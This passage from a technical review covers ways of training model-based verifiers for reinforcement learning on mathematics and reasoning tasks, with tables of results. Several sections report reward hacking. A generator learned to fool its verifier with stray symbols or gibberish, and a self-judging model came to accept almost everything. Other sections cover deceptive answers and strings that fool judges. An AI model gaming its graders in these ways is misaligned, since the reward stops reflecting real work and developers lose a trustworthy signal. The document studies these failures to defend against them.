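Suppose the generator answers the babysitting question with 8 dollars, including the invented bonus. When the student's explanation reaches the words "the mistake is", the teacher puts a high probability on "the bonus", because the reference solution it sees includes no bonus. The student learns to write the same thing without seeing the reference.

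The comparison in steps 3 and 4 uses text that the student wrote. A simpler method trains the student to reproduce judgements written by the teacher. Wu and Raghunathan tried this and found no gain. They suggest that the student learns only to continue the teacher's text. At test time it has to continue its own text, which becomes unlike its training data once it departs from what the teacher would have written.

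### From 1.5% to 21%

The researchers tested the verifier in a loop of up to 20 rounds. The generator answers a question, the verifier accepts or criticises the answer, and the generator revises it if it was criticised. They used only questions that are difficult for Qwen3-8B. It never solved the "hardest" questions in 32 attempts, and it solved the "hard" ones less than 20% of the time. The table gives the percentage of science questions each system got right.

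| System | Hardest | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no verifier | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained verifier | 2.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, STV verifier | 21.0 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.9 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 8.0 | 23.6 |

The reported fourteenfold gain is the rise from 1.5% to 21.0%. The ratio is so large partly because the researchers chose these questions because the model failed on them, so the starting figure was close to zero. On the hard set, the gain is nearly fourfold. In mathematics, training the verifier at most doubled the loop's accuracy, and on the hard problems it raised accuracy by a third, from 20.6% to 27.4%.

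Two other ways of training the verifier helped little on the mathematics problems. Rewarding it only for correct verdicts helped marginally, and adding a reward from GPT-5.2, which graded the verifier's explanations, had little effect. Training with the answer key can teach a verifier to recognize that a solution is wrong, but not to locate the error.

The verifier's explanations matter even when its verdicts are perfect. Wu and Raghunathan replaced the verdicts with the true ones and varied only the accompanying text. Compared with only stating that the solution seemed incorrect, the untrained verifier's explanations raised final accuracy on the hard problems by 5.2 points, and the trained verifier's raised it by a further 3.2. A score of 0 or 1 in a policy-gradient update doesn't contain this information. Training also improved the verdicts, since three to five times as many of the accepted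 solutions were correct when both verifiers accepted the same share.

A 4-billion-parameter verifier trained this way also raised the 8-billion-parameter generator's score on the hard problems to 26.4%, nearly matching the result with the larger verifier.

### Training the generator inside the loop

Wu and Raghunathan then froze the verifier and used it to train the generator. In each episode, the generator answers a problem and revises its answer after receiving the verifier's criticism. It gets a reward only if its final answer matches the answer key. They call this verifier-in-the-loop training.

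The verifier's text is part of the generator's prompt, but the generator's reward comes from an answer key. If the generator wrote a phrase that fooled the verifier, the loop would end with a wrong answer, which would score 0. This design therefore avoids the main danger of a model-based verifier, but only for questions that have an answer key.

The generator had been trained with RLVR until its accuracy stopped rising. Continuing RLVR for the same number of steps again did not raise it further, but training in the loop did, even when the generator later answered without a verifier. The next table shows these results beside the earlier ones for mathematics, in percent.

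| System | Hardest | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, one attempt | 2.7 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, revising with the STV verifier | 5.5 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3-8B after RLVR, one attempt | 10.7 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-8B after RLVR and training in the loop, one attempt | 14.7 | 47.7 |

This is the most direct comparison between training the generator and training a verifier, and at first it favours the generator. After ordinary RLVR, the model did better in a single attempt than the original model did with a trained verifier and up to 20 rounds of revision. Training a verifier may take less compute because its outputs are shorter, but the revisions use more compute for every question. Training a verifier becomes the better choice once RLVR has stopped helping.

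The trained verifier accounts for only part of the gain. Wu and Raghunathan repeated the training in the loop with the generator, instead of the STV, criticising its answers. Averaged over both sets, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% with the STV. About four fifths of the improvement therefore came from practice at revising with an untrained verifier. The trained verifier mattered more when the model could also revise at test time: accuracy was then 43.3% with it and 39.4% without it.

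### One model in both roles

A project can avoid keeping a second model by training one model to both solve problems and verify solutions. *From Solving to Verifying* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with GRPO-Verif, in which the model writes eight solutions to each problem and then judges each one. A rule-based checker scores the solutions, and a judgement is correct if it agrees with the checker. The method computes advantages separately for solutions and judgements, and weights the judgements by 0.2 in the update.

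Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 6,000 mathematics problems and averaged its accuracy in percent over four benchmarks.

| Training | Solving | Judging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 16.2 |
| GRPO on solutions only | 38.4 | 32.9 |
| GRPO-Verif | 38.5 | 37.1 |

Training the model to judge made it no better at solving problems. It also improved judging less than the average gain of 4.2 points suggests, because nearly all of that gain comes from AMC23, a set of 40 problems on which the model made six more correct judgements. The gain averaged 0.7 points on the other three benchmarks. Training on solving alone had already doubled the accuracy of the judgements, though probably not all of that increase reflects better judgement. The untrained model was right on only 16.2% of pass-or-fail questions, far worse than guessing, so it must often have failed to give a readable verdict.

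The rule-based checker is essential. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) tests one model as both generator and judge, with its own verdicts supplying the generator's reward. The model can increase its reward by writing better responses or by judging more leniently, and the update doesn't distinguish between the two. In the experiment, the judge came to answer yes to almost everything. Over 400 steps, the model's score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, fell by about 19 points, to well below where it started.

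### Grading proofs, and grading the grader

A proof in ordinary language has no final result that a program could compare with an answer key. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier for such proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Mathematicians graded a sample of model-written proofs as complete (1), sound with minor errors (0.5) or fundamentally flawed (0). The verifier then learned to list the problems in a proof and give it a grade. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its grade and the expert's.

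Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gives a flawed proof 0 earns the full reward even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. The researchers therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses as well, and used those grades to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the listed problems are real and justify the grade. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the grades less accurate. The meta-verifier also measured that quality, so some of the rise may come from analyses that it scores higher but that aren't better.

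Wu and Raghunathan got little from the same idea, but their result doesn't contradict this one. They used GPT-5.2 in place of a meta-verifier trained on expert grades, and they were trying to help a generator revise its answers.

Unlike verifier-in-the-loop training, this method uses the verifier's grade as the generator's reward. The generator also has to assess its own proof, and the total reward is 0.76 times the proof's grade plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. For a proof that deserves 0, the reward is 0 if the self-assessment gives it full marks and 0.24 if the flaw is described accurately. The reward is 1 for a complete proof that is assessed as complete. Before this training, the generator tended to label its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them.

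As the generator improves, its errors become harder to find, and experts take longer to grade its proofs. Shao and colleagues automated the grading for the last two rounds of training:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a problem, again several times, and a majority decides whether the problem is real.
3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest grade, the proof gets that grade.
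4. If no analysis reports a real problem, the proof gets 1.
5. The remaining proofs go to experts or out of the data.

The next verifier is then trained on the new grades. More compute makes these grades more accurate if the verifier misses errors at random. If one analysis has a 10% chance of finding a certain error, at least one of 64 independent analyses finds it 99.9% of the time. But if the verifier never recognises some kind of error, every analysis misses it, the proof gets a grade of 1, and the next verifier is trained to grade such proofs as correct. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic grades agreed well with those of experts, which suggests that such errors were not common at that stage.

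By expert grading, the final model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. For each problem, the system started from 64 proofs, analysed each 64 times and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. These results show that a trained verifier can support strong proof-writing, but not how much the verifier contributed, because the generator and the search also contributed.

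### Large gains in accuracy, small gains in reward

For questions with an answer key, the usual aim is to train a model that recognises equivalent answers better than a rule-based checker. xVerify is a family of small models fine-tuned for this. The 3-billion-parameter version correctly judged 90.4% of VerifyBench answers, compared with 67.0% for the rule-based Math-Verify. But Gupta and Joshi report that replacing Math-Verify with xVerify as the training reward improved the generator by only 0.8 points.

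The breakdown by answer type offers an explanation. xVerify leads by 95.0% to 55.0% on multiple-choice answers and by 90.2% to 51.6% on text answers, but by only 89.8% to 85.6% on numbers, which are common in mathematics training. A verifier's average accuracy can rise a great deal because it improves on types of answer that the generator seldom writes.

Using the model only where the rules are weak takes less compute. TinyV, as Gupta and Joshi describe it, consults a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier when the rule-based checker rejects an answer. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. The second check added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. The number of wrong answers TinyV accepts is unreported.

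Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested the same combination, which they call a hybrid verifier. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and measured its best average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. It reached 55.0% with rules alone and 57.3% when a general 1.5-billion-parameter model also checked the answers the rules rejected, which took 25.7% more training time. An earlier model, trained with rules on a tenth as much data and easier problems, had scored 53.2%. The larger, harder dataset added 1.8 points and the second check another 2.3, though these are single runs.

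The gain is larger than one would expect from the improvement in the verifier. The hybrid accepted only about three percentage points more of the right answers. If the verifier's errors were random, that would enlarge the average update by a few percent. But rule-based checkers often reject every right answer to a question, so the second check lets the model learn from some questions it could not learn from before.

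Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the small verifier on labelled examples. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it now accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But it did worse as a reward. After about 450 steps the training reward rose sharply, and the true reward, which GPT-4o estimated on 1,000 questions at each checkpoint, later fell steeply. The generator had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. Its best accuracy before the collapse was 55.6%.

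The researchers also tried 13 kinds of deceptive answer on each verifier. Four of the results, as the percentage of attempts that succeeded, show how little these averages predict:

| Verifier | Misleading opening | Empty symbols | Gibberish | Exploited in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model, 1.5B | 21.7 | 23.6 | 20.8 | No |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 35.0 | 29.5 | 10.6 | Yes |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | No |
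| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | Not trained against |

Fine-tuning halved the rate at which gibberish fooled the verifier, but gibberish was still one of the two exploits that the generator found. Huang and colleagues suspect that their generator was too weak to exploit the general model. Alternatively, a few particular strings may have fooled the fine-tuned verifier every time, which an average over many strings would hide. Such strings would matter because Egashira and colleagues found that a trigger has to work reliably to ruin training.

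xVerify's resistance probably comes from its form. It outputs a verdict directly, whereas the other verifiers first write out their reasoning, which a misleading answer can steer. When Huang and colleagues trained a generator against xVerify-3B, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the true one. They recommend verifiers of this kind where rules don't suffice. This advice applies to comparing an answer with a key. Finding a flaw in a long proof may well require the written reasoning.

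### How accurate is accurate enough

Yan and colleagues also used several judges as rewards to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, judges with at most 81% accuracy on VerifyBench made the model worse, and judges with at least 92% improved it. Half of the benchmark's answers are right, so accuracy is (1 + J)/2. The three relevant judges have the following values of J.

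| Judge | Accuracy | J | Effect on the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 0.22 | Worse |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 | Worse |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 | Better |

Random errors at a J of 0.62 would only slow training, as they did at an even lower J in the experiments of Lv and colleagues. The errors of the 1.7-billion-parameter judge must therefore have been systematic, or much more frequent on the generator's answers than on the benchmark. The 81% figure comes from a handful of judges and one small generator, so it isn't a general threshold.

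The figures are still a reason for caution about models that judge themselves without an answer key. Yan and colleagues tested 12 judges with the reference answers removed, and none scored above 80.2%.

### A verifier that works on one task only

A strong verifier can also raise accuracy on one task and lower it on another. Lin (2026), in *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, trained models that answer questions about images. The model wrote four answers to each question, and a much larger Gemini model scored them without seeing the correct answer. Training then raised the probability of the highest-scoring answer relative to the lowest-scoring one. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for one model-verifier pair on MathVista (mathematics with images) and the average change over six pairs on MMMU (university subjects).

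| Task and training signal | Training questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista, verifier's scores | +9.6 | +8.0 |
| MMMU, verifier's scores | +3.5 | −1.4 |
| MMMU, only answers the verifier was confident in | +5.9 | +1.0 |
| MMMU, correct labels | +6.7 | +0.8 |

The loop appeared to work on both tasks when judged only by the training questions. The drop on new MMMU questions is small, about three of 200, but for all six pairs, keeping only the confident answers gave better results than using all the answers.

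Lin separates two reasons for such a failure. The fidelity F is the cosine of the angle between the verifier's update and the update that correct labels would cause, and is related to the alignment coefficient ρ. The transferability T is the cosine of the angle between the correct updates for the training questions and for new ones. If the two angles add up to less than 90 degrees, a small step must help on new questions. On MathVista, F was 0.76 and T was 0.78, or about 41 and 39 degrees, so a small step was guaranteed to help. For one pair on MMMU, F was 0.38 and T was 0.31, or about 68 and 72 degrees. These add up to 140 degrees, so there was no such guarantee, and the verifier's update pointed slightly away from the one that would have helped on new questions, with a cosine of −0.13. Keeping only the confident answers raised this cosine to +0.22.

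The last row of the table shows the most any verifier could have helped. Even training on correct labels improved accuracy on new MMMU questions by only 0.8 points, so the larger problem was that what the model learned from 700 training questions didn't carry over to new ones. The generator also limited accuracy. For the smallest model with the newer Gemini verifier, at least one of the four answers was right on 58% of the questions, and the answer the verifier picked was right on 41%. A perfect verifier would have closed that 17-point gap, but the 42% of questions with no right answer needed a generator that could solve them at least once in four attempts.

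### Verifiers go out of date

Song and colleagues found that the generation–verification gap grows with the verifier's capability and shrinks with the generator's. Part of the shrinkage is unavoidable, because a generator that is mostly right leaves little to filter out. But a stronger generator's mistakes are also harder to detect. *Variation in Verification*, a 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, is the source for the verifier mentioned earlier, which caught 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers and 17% of a strong one's.

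The formula for the gap shows how much each effect matters. Suppose the verifier always rejects 10% of right answers. If the generator is right 30% of the time and the verifier catches 68% of its errors, J is 0.58 and the gap is 25 points. If the generator improves to 80% and the verifier still catches 68% of errors, the gap falls to 12 points. If the verifier has gone out of date and catches only 17%, J is 0.07 and the gap is 1 point, so most of those 12 points are lost.

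In the same study, the verifier rejected 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter of the questions and 49% of those to the hardest quarter. A strong generator has the most to learn from the hard questions, where the verifier is least able to recognise a right answer. Zhou and colleagues took these measurements on fixed generators, not during training, so it is still unknown how fast a verifier declines within one run.

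Rule-based checkers also get worse as models get stronger, even with a perfect answer key. Huang and colleagues found that these checkers accepted a smaller share of correct answers from stronger models, because those models solve problems whose answers take more complicated forms. On one difficult set of problems, the checkers accepted 78% of correct answers.

STV and DeepSeekMath-V2 both address this problem by training the verifier on what the current generator writes. When the generator had been through RLVR, Wu and Raghunathan also started the verifier from that generator's parameters, so that it began with the same abilities. They trained the generator in the loop for only one round, so their results don't show whether the gains continue when training alternates between the two models. Shao and colleagues did alternate, training the verifier first in each round and then starting the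 generator from it. Practice at solving problems doesn't improve verification enough on its own, since Wu and Raghunathan found that RLVR made their generator only slightly better at judging its own answers.

Verifiers also need to be trained against new exploits. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that researchers fine-tuned to reject strings that had fooled it. During training, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses seen without the fine-tuning recurred. But a new search found other strings that fooled the fine-tuned judges 9% to 31% of the time.

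Tasks without a verifier need one before such a cycle can begin. *Veritas* (2026) uses a coding agent to write verifiers for agent tasks. It notes that the agent normally checks its code by running tests, but a new verifier has none. A flaw in the verifier is also hard to notice within the loop, because nothing else there checks whether an attempt succeeded, so the model learns to exploit the flaw instead of doing the task.

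A fixed retraining schedule would be hard to justify, since the verifier's decline depends on the generator's progress. Huang and colleagues' check at every checkpoint is a better signal of when to retrain, because a growing gap between the training reward and a trusted score on the generator's latest answers shows that the verifier is failing. Based on Lin's results, this check should include some questions the loop has never used.
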